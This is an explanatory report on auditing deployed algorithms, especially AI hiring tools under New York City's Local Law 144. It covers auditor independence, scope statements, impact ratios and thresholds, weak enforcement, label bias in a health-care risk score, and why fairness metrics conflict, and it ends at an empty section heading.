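# Auditing deployed algorithms: setting criteria, arranging independent review and demonstrating transparency

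## What an algorithm audit is and who takes part

Some employers use software to score job applicants from a résumé, a recorded interview or the results of an online game. A recruiter then reads the applications that score above a cut-off and may never open the rest. Applicants below it usually cannot find out whether the score had anything to do with the job, and the employer, which bought the software from another firm, may not know either.

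An algorithm audit is a structured check of a deployed algorithm against stated criteria, with a report to someone who can act on the result. Anyone who runs an audit, or must decide whether to believe one, needs to know who checked the algorithm, what standard they used, and how they showed the result. These questions apply both to a score that ranks benefit claimants by fraud risk and to a recommender that picks the next video.

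### What separates an audit from its neighbours

People use the word "audit" loosely. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, noted that almost any empirical study of an algorithm had come to be called an audit. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, needed a stricter definition to decide which academic papers to count (they ended with 341). They required an independent assessment of an identified target, against stated expectations, with accountability as its aim. This definition excludes a fairness paper about a model trained for that paper, since the target isn't a real system. It also excludes tests that a vendor's engineers run on their own work, though a separate team inside the same company can qualify. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, makes the same distinction and would call a product team's check of its own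 work an "evaluation" or "assurance" exercise.

An impact assessment has a wider scope than an audit and often comes earlier. Its writers ask what harm the hiring tool might do and to whom, and they need not give a pass or fail result. Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, places such inquiries on a scale that runs from open exploration of possible harms to testing for one harm against a defined metric. Audits against fixed criteria sit near the narrow end. Some writers do not separate the two. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), a paper on auditing social media, includes a definition of algorithmic audits as "assessments of the algorithm's negative impact on the rights and interests of stakeholders", which is close to a definition of an impact assessment. According to the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, lawmakers who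 write "audit" may mean either a self-assessment or a rigorous independent review, so the word alone does little to show which one a statute requires.

A benchmark test runs a model on a fixed set of items and returns a score. An auditor may use that score as evidence, but it measures only how the model performs on those items, not what happens when an employer applies a cut-off to real applicants. In routine monitoring, the employer's staff track the tool's figures for real applicants each week to catch faults, but they report to their own managers, and nobody outside receives a conclusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the developers of the most capable AI models, recommends that auditors combine the two, because changes to a system can make a sound audit conclusion misleading within days or weeks.

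In a transparency report, the company chooses what to tell the public. Brundage and colleagues treat such disclosure as a baseline; an auditor can go further by checking its accuracy and examining material too sensitive to publish. So a system can be auditable without being open to the public. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, define auditability as a system's capacity to be independently evaluated against set standards, which depends on factors such as documentation, traceable data and access to logs. A hiring tool could have all of these without any of them being public.

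*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "audit" only for the examination of the technology, and "assurance" for that examination plus a review of the organisation's processes. The researchers preferred "assurance" partly because "audit" has punitive connotations.

### Criterion, metric, threshold, evidence, opinion

A criterion is a requirement precise enough that the system could fail it. The worry that a hiring tool favours men is too vague to test, and restating it as "the tool should treat women fairly" does not make it precise enough.

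The auditor needs a metric, the quantity to measure, and a threshold, the value at which the tool fails. A common metric is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants whom the tool advances. For the threshold, the auditor might use the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb that treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact.

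In an invented example, the tool advances 200 of 500 men (40%) and 120 of 400 women (30%). The impact ratio is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75, and the tool fails. Had it advanced ten more women, the ratio would have been 0.81 and the tool would have passed. When a result is this close to the threshold, it matters a good deal when the auditor set the threshold, because an auditor who has already seen 0.75 can usually find reasons to choose 0.7. Bogen recommends that evaluators define the range of acceptable results before they run the test.

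The evidence is what the auditor uses to get those figures, such as records of the tool's actual decisions or test applications that the auditor wrote and submitted. It matters whether the auditor counted the applicants from the raw records or accepted a spreadsheet from the employer. The audit opinion is the formal conclusion on whether the tool met the criterion, and the level of assurance expresses how much evidence supports that conclusion. The opinion covers only the criterion, so a tool with an impact ratio of 0.95 could still be worthless at picking good employees.

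Birhane and colleagues describe a full audit as having four stages, of which this measuring is the third. The auditor first has to discover which harms to look for, perhaps from the complaints of people the system affected, and then identify the standard, which can be as loose as a list of ethical principles or as exact as the four-fifths rule. After measuring, the auditor has to get the findings to people who can use them. Not every audit includes all four stages.

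### The parties, and three kinds of auditor

The vendor supplies the hiring tool, and the deployer, in this case the employer, uses it to make decisions. Either can be the auditee, the organisation whose system the auditor examines. The vendor typically holds the code and the training data, while the employer holds the records of who got an interview and may set the cut-off. A regulator may order the audit, receive the report or impose penalties based on its findings. Applicants have the most at stake but are usually not party to the contract.

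*Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) sorts audits by the auditor's relationship to the organization being audited. In a first-party audit, an organization's own team audits its algorithms. An internal review at Amazon, for example, found that a hiring algorithm the company was considering discriminated against women. Amazon abandoned the algorithm, and the case made headlines in 2018. Internal auditors have the best access, though the public seldom learns what they find. None of the first-party auditors surveyed for the paper reported lacking the data or technical access they needed.

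A second-party auditor is a contractor, as in the audits of two hiring-tool vendors, HireVue and pymetrics. The consultancy ORCAA audited HireVue by assessing its documentation and interviewing people inside and outside the company. HireVue then drew criticism for misrepresenting the results and for putting the final report behind a non-disclosure agreement. The researchers Wilson and Mislove, contracted by pymetrics, examined the firm's code, tested its performance on deliberately biased data, and published their full method and results. But when pymetrics marketed the study as a "third-party audit", members of the research community objected in an open letter that the company had funded it and that several of its employees were co-authors.

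Third-party auditors have no contract with the auditee. The news organisation ProPublica, for example, had no contract with Northpointe when it analysed the firm's scores for predicting whether defendants would reoffend. It found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the scores had more often flagged Black defendants than white defendants as likely to do so. Third-party auditors can publish freely but often lack inside access.

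The open letter was partly a dispute over a label, and authors use these labels differently. If an employer hires and pays an audit firm to check its tool, this is a second-party audit under the definitions above. Birhane and colleagues would call the firm internal, because they count any auditor with a contract as internal, including the "independent auditors" of the EU's Digital Services Act. Verma and colleagues would call it external, because it is not the organisation's own team. Brundage and colleagues would probably accept it as a third party if enough safeguards protected it from the client's influence. A reader learns more from finding out who chose the auditor, who paid and who could block publication than from the label.

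### Two roots

Algorithm auditing grew partly out of discrimination testing by outsiders. In the 1940s and 1950s, as Vecchione and colleagues recount, American civic groups worked with researchers to document unequal treatment. In the 1970s the US Department of Housing and Urban Development sponsored large-scale tests in which people went out and sought homes. Later researchers often sent paper applicants instead. Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 job advertisements with similar résumés under different names, and those with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to draw a callback. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) proposed applying the method to internet platforms. Algorithm auditors took from discrimination testing the controlled comparison and the practice of working without the auditee's consent. The housing researchers wanted to measure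 how common discrimination was, not to investigate a particular landlord, whereas an algorithm audit usually concerns one named system. Algorithm audits can also share a weakness of the earlier tests, which often stopped before the final decision. In an analysis of over 100 employment studies that Vecchione and colleagues cite, only 13 followed applicants as far as a job offer. Similarly, an audit that stops at a hiring tool's score misses what the recruiter does next.

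Algorithm auditing's other root is financial auditing, whose practitioners work by invitation or legal duty. An independent reviewer reads confidential records and gives an opinion on statements prepared by the company's management. Brundage and colleagues would keep that separation between preparing a statement and verifying it, and would also keep the accountants' distinction between error and fraud, which takes more rigorous work to detect. The analogy is imperfect because accounting has settled standards and licensed auditors, and a company under financial audit has to hand over its data. Danaé Metaxa, a computer scientist who co-wrote the 2026 book *Auditing AI*, told Penn Engineering in *Opening AI’s Black Box* (2026) that AI auditors typically work from the outside, without the auditee's cooperation. As of January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that an accreditation programme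 for auditors of frontier AI, and a body to oversee those auditors, still needed to be created.

Algorithm audits also differ from financial audits in a way that more institutions would not change. Accountants can disagree about how to value an asset, but they work within a shared set of rules. Fairness has several reasonable metrics, and a tool cannot satisfy all of them at once, as Reid Blackman of the consultancy Virtue pointed out to Costanza-Chock and colleagues. Someone has to choose among them, which is partly an ethical decision.

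### What an audit can do

Costanza-Chock and colleagues studied who audits algorithms and how. They identified 438 people at 189 organisations, received 152 survey responses and interviewed ten leaders in the field. Only 56 respondents had taken part in an audit, and most respondents were in the United States, so the percentages come from a small sample skewed towards one country. Just 7% of the auditors used a standardised framework and set of tools. The researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process, and four supplied a link to actual results. Some 41% said it was critical to involve the people most at risk of harm, but only two auditors could point to documentation showing they had done so.

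These figures describe the field before New York City's law on hiring tools, Local Law 144, took effect in 2023, and before any audit under the Digital Services Act. Researchers have still not settled on a common approach. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, reviewed 58 documents on audits that look beyond the model to the system around it. Nearly two-thirds proposed a new approach instead of applying an existing one. Their search ended in November 2024.

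The survey result most relevant to the value of an audit is that 80% of the auditors had recommended changes that the auditee never made. Of the 43 who answered a question about unmet needs, 28 lacked any commitment from auditees to fix problems within a set time. Diakopoulos argues that regulators, courts or citizens have to understand and use the information an audit produces. Audits miss some harms because those harms appear only over long periods or are hard to measure. A poor audit can be worse than none. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of audits of software that interprets DNA evidence, includes a warning about "audit washing", in which an audit lends credibility to a system that does not work.

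In one early case, a regulator acted on what an audit found. American Airlines ran a reservation system called SABRE, which travel agents used to book flights on many airlines. Rival carriers noticed that their flights were missing from its search results and compiled data on the pattern, which Metaxa counts among the earliest known AI audits. American's president, Robert Crandall, told Congress that the company had built the system to give its own flights preferential display. According to Sandvig and colleagues, the US Civil Aeronautics Board required operators of reservation systems in 1984 to tell anyone who asked which criteria they used to order flights and how much weight they gave to each.

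## Deciding which system is audited

Everyone in the dispute over SABRE knew which system they were arguing about. With a hiring tool this is less obvious, because one vendor's model may score applicants for dozens of employers, each with its own settings. Before anyone measures anything, the auditor and the auditee need a scope statement, a short written description of what the audit covers. For an invented employer it could read:

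> The audit covers the screening of applicants for customer-service jobs at the employer's New York office from 1 January to 30 June 2026. Version 4.2 of the vendor's model scored each application, and the employer rejected applicants who scored below 40. The audit includes the recruiters' choice of whom to interview from the rest. It tests the vendor's claim that the tool advances men and women at similar rates. It does not cover job advertising or the interviews.

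The biggest choice is usually whether to include the recruiters in the audit. An audit of the model alone is cheaper, and a vendor can commission one and show it to every client. But it would miss recruiters overruling the score more readily for some applicants than for others, which may happen, and the effect of any other automated tools that feed into the same decision. An auditor who examines the whole process should count applicants at each stage separately. Otherwise nobody would know whether a gap between men and women at the interview stage came from the score or from the recruiters, and so which to fix.

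The version and the period matter because vendors change their models. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit each year and publish a summary. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covers every audit the researchers could find under that law, which by November 2024 came to 116 audits in 44 reports. Of the 25 reports from 2023, 13 had a follow-up in 2024, but without version numbers the researchers struggled to tell whether a different impact ratio meant that the tool had changed. Some of the newer reports appeared to use data from the same period as the old ones. The law requires the date when the employer first used the tool, but the researchers could not find it in 86% of the audits. In 62% they could not find which job the tool was used for, though the law does not require that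 information.

The scope statement should also list the claims being tested, since vendors can claim much more in their marketing than an audit supports. One vendor in the collection wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". Audits under Local Law 144 compare applicants by sex and race, so they cannot support such a claim for age or disability.

### One tool at two cut-offs

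Suppose that two employers use the same scoring tool and each receives applications from 1,000 men and 1,000 women, with the same distribution of scores at both employers. The men's scores vary more than the women's, so there are more men at both the top and the bottom. The first employer has many vacancies and rejects only applicants who score below 40. The second has few and advances only those who score 80 or more. An auditor who knows neither cut-off uses the median score, 60, instead.

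| Cut-off | Men advanced | Women advanced | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (first employer) | 750 | 950 | 0.79 for men |
| 60 (auditor) | 500 | 500 | 1.00 |
| 80 (second employer) | 250 | 100 | 0.40 for women |

The tool gets a perfect result when the auditor tests it at the median, but neither employer uses it that way. Both employers fail the four-fifths rule, one because it rejects too many men and the other too many women.

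The numbers are invented, but Local Law 144 audits do use the median. For tools that produce a score, they compare the share of each group that scores above the sample's median. Gerchick and colleagues call this unrealistic, because employers set their own thresholds. Auditors may also pool data from several employers, so an employer can publish an audit that includes very few of its own applicants, or in theory none. Reports that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted about HireVue tools seemed to include results from the same underlying analyses.

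Pooling can hide differences between jobs too. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, obtained about 4.2 million applications that pymetrics had scored for 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. When the researchers tested each position separately, 10.6% of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants had an impact ratio below 0.8 and a statistically significant gap. These positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, quotes Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, explaining that if a model favours a group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs, the averages look balanced.

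The outside researchers funded by pymetrics had inspected seven of its models and found that the firm constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. That finding and the later one can both be right, because the later one concerns what happened when real people applied for jobs rather than how the firm built those seven models.

A narrow scope leaves less data to test. More than half of the 1,746 positions dropped out of the test for Black applicants, and an auditor who looks at one employer over six months will often have even less data. Grouping similar jobs only partly solves this. When Bommasani and colleagues grouped positions by occupation, the average impact ratios fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering, although individual positions in other fields had failed. An auditor who has to pool positions should at least list them and the cut-offs, so that readers know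 what the average might conceal.

### Who decides whether the law applies

When an audit is compulsory, the law decides which systems need one. Local Law 144 applies to software based on machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or artificial intelligence, if employers use it to "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions about hiring or promotion. Under the city's rules, an employer meets this test if it does any one of the following:

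- It relies on the tool's score, ranking or classification and considers nothing else.
- It gives that output more weight than any other criterion.
- It uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human decisions.

Coverage depends on how the employer uses the score. The law applies to an employer that gives the score 40% of the weight and nothing else more than 30%, but not to one that gives the same score 30% and work experience 35%. An applicant could be scored by the same model at both firms but protected by an audit at only one, as Wright and colleagues (2024) point out in *Null Compliance*. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their use of the score, and the law offers no formal way to challenge that decision.

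Employers also have an incentive to conclude that Local Law 144 does not apply to them. The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so a poor result does not violate it, but a published ratio of 0.6 could help a federal regulator or a rejected applicant bring a discrimination case. The penalty for ignoring the law is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year and note that discrimination cases can cost much more.

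### Null compliance

In October and November 2023, about four months after the law took effect, Wright's team had 155 Cornell University students search, as job seekers would, for audit reports and for the notices that must tell applicants about the tool. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, checking its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The team then reviewed the students' findings and emailed employers to ask whether it had missed anything.

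| Employers | Searched | Audit reports found | Notices found |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both documents, but the study does not show that some 95% of employers were breaking the law. An employer with no report may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or may never have heard of the law. It may still be looking for an auditor, or it may have an audit and be keeping it private or have posted it somewhere hard to find. Employers may also send notices by email or post, which the students would not have seen because they did not submit applications.

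Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". A missing report does not prove a breach, because outsiders cannot tell whether the employer had to publish one. They can count the employers that comply, but they don't know how many are required to.

Of the 26 employers that answered the team's emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but chose not to for New York jobs, which is arguably a success for the law. One employer in the study published an audit with a long disclaimer that the law didn't cover its tool. The sample leaned towards firms that hire Cornell graduates, so rates for warehouse or retail work may differ.

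The published reports may be the favorable ones. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The interviews are second-hand evidence, and Gerchick and colleagues' larger collection is less favorable, with at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. Even so, the published audits can't be assumed to be a fair sample of the tools in use.

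### The Comptroller's review of enforcement

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had an ineffective system for enforcing the law from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had checked 32 published audits and identified one problem, while the Comptroller's staff identified at least 17 potential problems in the same set.

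Timko and Schmidt, whose firm, DCI Consulting, sells these audits, also give the figures of 32 and 17 in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They explain that the 17 are potential violations of particular requirements, such as the auditor's independence or public posting, so they are not necessarily 17 companies. The 32 companies came from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union that listed employers with published audits. The comparison therefore measures how carefully the city read existing reports, and does not estimate how many employers should have published a report and did not.

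The department relied mainly on complaints to find those employers, and it received very few. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's information line, and 75% never reached the department. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer. Cunningham and Witt (2026) report in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* that the department also made little use of the city's technology office, even when it had to decide whether a tool fell under the law.

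Sources disagree about whether the department could have looked for breaches itself. Wright's team wrote that the law gave it no power to do so. The Comptroller's staff concluded that it could but rarely did. They are probably right, because the department defended its approach by citing limited resources rather than limited powers. The department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to use interviews and demonstrations of tools. But Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints. Applicants seldom know enough to complain, so this refusal left null compliance in place.

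The department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, who had been in office for ten months by November 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a new Research and Analytics Division, and advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. Law firms have an interest in telling clients that enforcement is coming, and DLA Piper had already done so in January. In an autumn 2026 speech, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, Levine stressed the enforcement of existing laws. New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. These changes give the city more capacity to investigate, but they do not change the coverage test.

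### Remedies and their costs

Wright and colleagues would define coverage by the system's purpose. The law would apply to any system that turns job seekers' data into a simplified score or ranking, whatever weight the employer claims to give it. This would remove the easiest way to avoid an audit, but it would also remove the incentive that employers have under the present test to rely less on the score. Many more tools would need audits, but only 11 auditors produced all the reports in the Gerchick collection.

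Some states have combined a broad definition with lighter duties. According to Cunningham and Witt, Connecticut will require notices instead of audits from October 2027 for tools whose output is a "substantial factor" in an employment decision. Employers will still have to judge what counts as substantial. Illinois has defined artificial intelligence broadly since January 2026 and prohibits employers from using it in ways that have a discriminatory effect. It also requires notice, but by mid-June the state had postponed the rules on what a notice must contain.

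A mandatory declaration of non-use would address the silence. Each year an employer would either file its audit or sign a statement that it uses no covered tool. If it believed its tool fell outside the law, it would name the tool and explain how recruiters use the score. The regulator could treat a false statement as a breach in its own right. The paperwork would fall on every employer, including those with no such software. Some would make honest mistakes, because AI features come embedded in broader software. Self-reporting is also weak on its own. City & State (2026) reports that the Comptroller, in a separate review of the city government's own AI, raised concerns that the city relies on agencies to report which tools they use. Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers register a compliant audit with the regulator before they use a covered tool. That would create a central record,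 but an employer that thought its tool was exempt would still file nothing.

Spot checks would make declarations harder to fake. The regulator would pick employers at random from those that had filed no audit, watch a demonstration of their hiring software and interview recruiters. This would also show how many of these employers were using a covered tool without an audit, which Wright's team could not establish. If 20 out of 100 employers checked were doing so, the rate among all employers that had filed no audit would be about 20%, give or take 8 percentage points. The checks would take up the time of many employers that had done nothing wrong. They would also need more skilled staff than a review of published reports does, because an inspector has to establish how much weight recruiters give the score in practice, which the employer may not have recorded.

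## Setting criteria that a system can fail

No hiring tool can fail an audit under Local Law 144, because the law sets no minimum impact ratio. Finding every employer that skipped its audit would not change this. An auditor who wants a test that a tool could fail has to set a minimum ratio.

### From a promise to a decision rule

Most criteria begin as a duty in a law or a promise in a brochure, worded too loosely to test. The auditor makes them testable by specifying five more things. The table shows them for the fictional employer whose scope statement covered six months of applications for customer-service jobs.

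| Step | In the hiring audit |
|---|---|
| Duty or promise | The vendor claims that the tool advances men and women at similar rates |
| Property | At the employer's cut-off of 40, the tool advances nearly the same share of women as of men |
| Metric | The impact ratio |
| Threshold | 0.8 |
| Evidence | The tool's record of every application from January to June 2026, which the auditor counts |
| Decision rule | The tool fails if the ratio is below 0.8; if fewer than 100 men or 100 women applied, the auditor gives no opinion |

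A threshold still needs a decision rule, because the same result can pass or fail depending on how the rule treats uncertainty. In the earlier example, the tool advanced 200 of 500 men and 120 of 400 women, a ratio of 0.75. With so few applicants, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.62 to 0.90. The tool fails under the rule in the table, but not under a rule that fails a tool only if the whole interval lies below 0.8. Either rule is defensible, and the auditor has to choose one before seeing the data. The rule should also cover missing records, because otherwise an employer could leave out the records from a month with bad results.

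In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), Lam and colleagues developed a full set of criteria for Local Law 144. In their method, which they call a "criterion audit", an independent outsider checks the system against published conditions, and the system complies only if it meets all of them. Each condition must let the auditor reach an unambiguous opinion from evidence the auditor can get. All the authors work for BABL AI, a for-profit firm that has used the framework for these audits since 2022, and they acknowledge that their firm benefits if audits spread.

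Their list has 14 criteria, most with several sub-criteria. Eight concern the statistics, three the auditee's governance and three its assessment of risks, although the law demands only the statistics. Applied to the invented employer, the list would require it to:

- disclose every setting that users can change, say which ones affect who advances, and justify the cut-off of 40;
- explain any use of test data, and show that its historical data were too few;
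- report the uncertainty of each impact ratio, and the size and selection rate of any group it left out for being too small;
- name a person or committee that is responsible for bias and has influence over changes to the product.

The requirement about settings would have exposed the problem of the auditor who tested at a cut-off of 60 when neither employer used it.

In this version the auditee does the analysis and the auditor checks it, first reading the documents and then verifying them, for instance by watching the auditee repeat a calculation. Lam and colleagues concede that direct testing by the auditor may protect better against rubber-stamping, but they consider checking more efficient for large audits of companies that have internal audit teams.

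The list is weakest for tools that do badly. If a group's impact ratio is below 0.8, the auditee must justify the group's disadvantage. A tool with a ratio of 0.6 can therefore still meet the criterion if the auditor accepts the justification, and two auditors may well disagree about whether to accept it. An auditor could tighten the criterion by stating in advance which justifications are acceptable. These might include evidence that the score predicts job performance and that no available alternative predicts it as well with a smaller gap between groups.

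### Does the metric measure the right thing?

A precise criterion can still test the wrong thing. Lam and colleagues give the example of a tool that lists candidates over several pages. Recruiters are much more likely to contact those on the first page. An auditor who counts everyone on the list as "advanced" will find no gap between men and women, even if nearly all the women are on page four.

The best-known case is a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. It predicted each patient's future health-care costs as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, compared Black and white patients with the same risk score and found that the Black patients were considerably sicker, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. Because Black patients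 had less access to care, health systems had spent less on them, so the algorithm gave them lower scores than equally ill white patients. Removing the disparity would have raised Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* uses this as a well-known case of "label bias", in which a model learns to predict a skewed substitute for the outcome that matters. Ordinary accuracy tests can miss it, because comparing predicted costs with actual costs checks the algorithm against the same skewed substitute. Obermeyer's team found the problem by comparing patients from each group who had the same score on a measure closer to need. An auditor can turn that comparison into a criterion, for example that Black and white patients with the same score should have nearly the same number of active chronic conditions. This measure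 is also imperfect, since people who seldom see a doctor have fewer diagnoses.

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out that the study covered one algorithm at one academic medical centre. However, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients, so it was not limited to one hospital. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined predicted costs with predicted chronic conditions. This target reduced the bias by 86% on one measure. Other vendors' products may or may not have the same fault.

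*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* asks auditors to check whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. A model's inputs can also mislead. The checklist cites a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were significant predictors. These aren't relevant to strokes, but they are signs that a patient uses a lot of health care. Such a model may work less well for patients who use little health care.

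### When someone has already chosen the objective

In *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) generalize from the health-care case to warn of "bias laundering", the risk that auditors who start work after the objective is settled will end up vouching for an unequal policy. Officials make a political choice about what to predict, engineers translate it into a technical target, and the choice reaches the public with an auditor's approval. This can happen without anyone intending to hide anything.

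Suppose a benefits agency buys a score that predicts which claimants it has overpaid. An auditor can find the score equally accurate for every ethnic group without ever asking why the agency isn't also looking for people it has underpaid.

Ragnedda and Ruiu want auditors to ask who defined the problem, who controls the system, who gains and who bears the errors, and who can contest a decision. An auditor can turn parts of these questions into criteria. One criterion is that the agency has a dated document naming the people who chose the target, the alternatives they considered and the reasons for their choice. Another is that a claimant can reach an official with the power to reverse a decision within, say, ten working days. An auditor can also measure burdens that the agency leaves out of its accounts, such as the weeks that wrongly flagged claimants spend on appeals.

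No threshold can settle whether the agency should be looking for overpayments at all, and an auditor has no mandate to overrule a legislature. The auditor can still state the target on the first page of the report, say what that target leaves out, and refuse to call the system "fair" after testing it against one objective. If the auditee refuses to let anyone examine the choice of target, the auditor should report the refusal or turn down the work.

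### Why fairness metrics conflict

Even with an agreed objective, the auditor has to choose among measures of fairness that cannot all be equal across groups. Suppose the agency's score flags claims for investigation in two groups of 1,000 claims each, and that 40% of claims in the first group and 20% in the second contain an overpayment. In each group, the system finds 75% of the overpayments, and 75% of its flags are correct.

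| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Real overpayments | 400 | 200 |
| Overpayments found | 300 (75%) | 150 (75%) |
| Claims flagged | 400 (40%) | 200 (20%) |
| Flags that are right | 300 of 400 (75%) | 150 of 200 (75%) |
| Correct claims wrongly flagged | 100 of 600 (16.7%) | 50 of 800 (6.25%) |

The vendor can truthfully say that the system is equally good at finding overpayments in both groups and that a flag is equally likely to be correct in both. But claimants in the first group who have done nothing wrong are almost three times as likely to face an investigation as those in the second.

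This is a matter of arithmetic. Call the true rate *p*, the share of true cases found *r*, and the share of flags that are right *v*. The true cases found make up *rp* of the group. They are a fraction *v* of all flags, so the wrong flags make up *rp*(1 − *v*)/*v*. Dividing by the share of people who are not true cases gives the false-positive rate:

false-positive rate = *r* × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

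With *r* and *v* both at 0.75, the false-positive rate is a quarter of *p*/(1 − *p*), which is 16.7% for one group and 6.25% for the other. If *r* and *v* are the same for both groups, the false-positive rates can match only if the true rates *p* also match or the system never flags anyone wrongly.

The agency could lower the cut-off for the second group until the system flagged 16.7% of that group's correct claims, as it does in the first group. The system would then wrongly flag 133 people in the second group instead of 50, and nobody in the first group would be better off. Even if the lower cut-off also caught all 200 overpayments, only 60% of the second group's flags would be right, compared with 75% in the first.

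The auditor therefore has to justify the choice of metric by what a flag does to people. If a flag freezes someone's payments, the false-positive rate deserves the most weight. ProPublica found that Northpointe's scores treated Black defendants worse on this measure. In the health-care programme a flag brought help, so the concern was the sick patients whom the algorithm missed. For hiring, the four-fifths rule compares selection rates. The benefits score does badly by that measure because it flags one group twice as often as the other.

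The auditor must also justify the true rates, which come from records. If the agency used to investigate the first group more often, it will have found more overpayments there, and part of the gap between 40% and 20% would be due to the extra investigations. This problem would not affect the flag rates, but every other percentage in the table depends on knowing which claims were really wrong.

A careful auditor would report the metrics that did not decide the result as well as the one that did, and state how large a gap was tolerable and who set that limit. Lam and colleagues list expert disagreement about fairness as one difficulty in writing audit standards, because the criteria must also be practical for large numbers of audits.

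### Who writes the criteria

Legislators have the best claim to settle questions of value, such as whether wrongly investigating someone is worse than missing an overpayment, but they rarely settle them with numbers. New York City prescribed a metric for hiring tools but set no threshold, and the EU's Digital Services Act uses words such as "timely" and "frequently". A regulator can turn such words into figures, and revise the figures as it learns, if it has staff who understand the systems.

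If no one else sets the criteria, the auditor may end up writing them. Auditors know what they can test, but clients can choose which auditor to hire. Lam and colleagues warn that little prevents an auditor from making an audit as easy as possible to pass to win business.

The people a system affects often know about harms that nobody else has thought to measure. Ragnedda and Ruiu want these people to have a say in a system's objectives before anyone uses it. They note that the EU AI Act's rules on assessing risks to fundamental rights only encourage the participation of affected groups "where appropriate". It is also hard to decide who would speak for them, since some groups, such as rejected job applicants, have no association to represent them.

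Standards bodies are supposed to supply the technical detail that laws lack. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers the policies, roles and procedures that an organisation uses to manage its AI systems. A vendor that follows it should have a process for handling the risk of bias, but the standard does not set an impact ratio that a hiring tool must reach. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* places it among the guidance that organisations use mainly to govern themselves. The paper proposes that outsiders judge both the process and its results, because either alone gives incomplete evidence about the system. It treats the idea that better processes lead to better systems as widely accepted, but says that proving it would take long studies across many fields.

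The EU has tied its AI Act to more specific standards. A high-risk system that conforms to a "harmonised" standard, one that the EU has requested and published in its Official Journal, is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. This makes the people who write the standards very influential. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated on 21 October 2026, the European Commission asked the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC for the texts in May 2023. They missed the April 2025 deadline and an extended deadline of August 2025. One standard appeared in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. The delay is one reason the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

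The one finished standard covers the provider's quality management, so it also concerns the organisation more than how a tool behaves. For most of the Act's requirements, an auditor who wants to test a system now still has to derive criteria from the law itself.

There are also doubts about how the standards are written. Lam and colleagues think it is reasonable to worry that companies may shape standards to suit themselves. In November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

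### Audits that met the standard and still fell short

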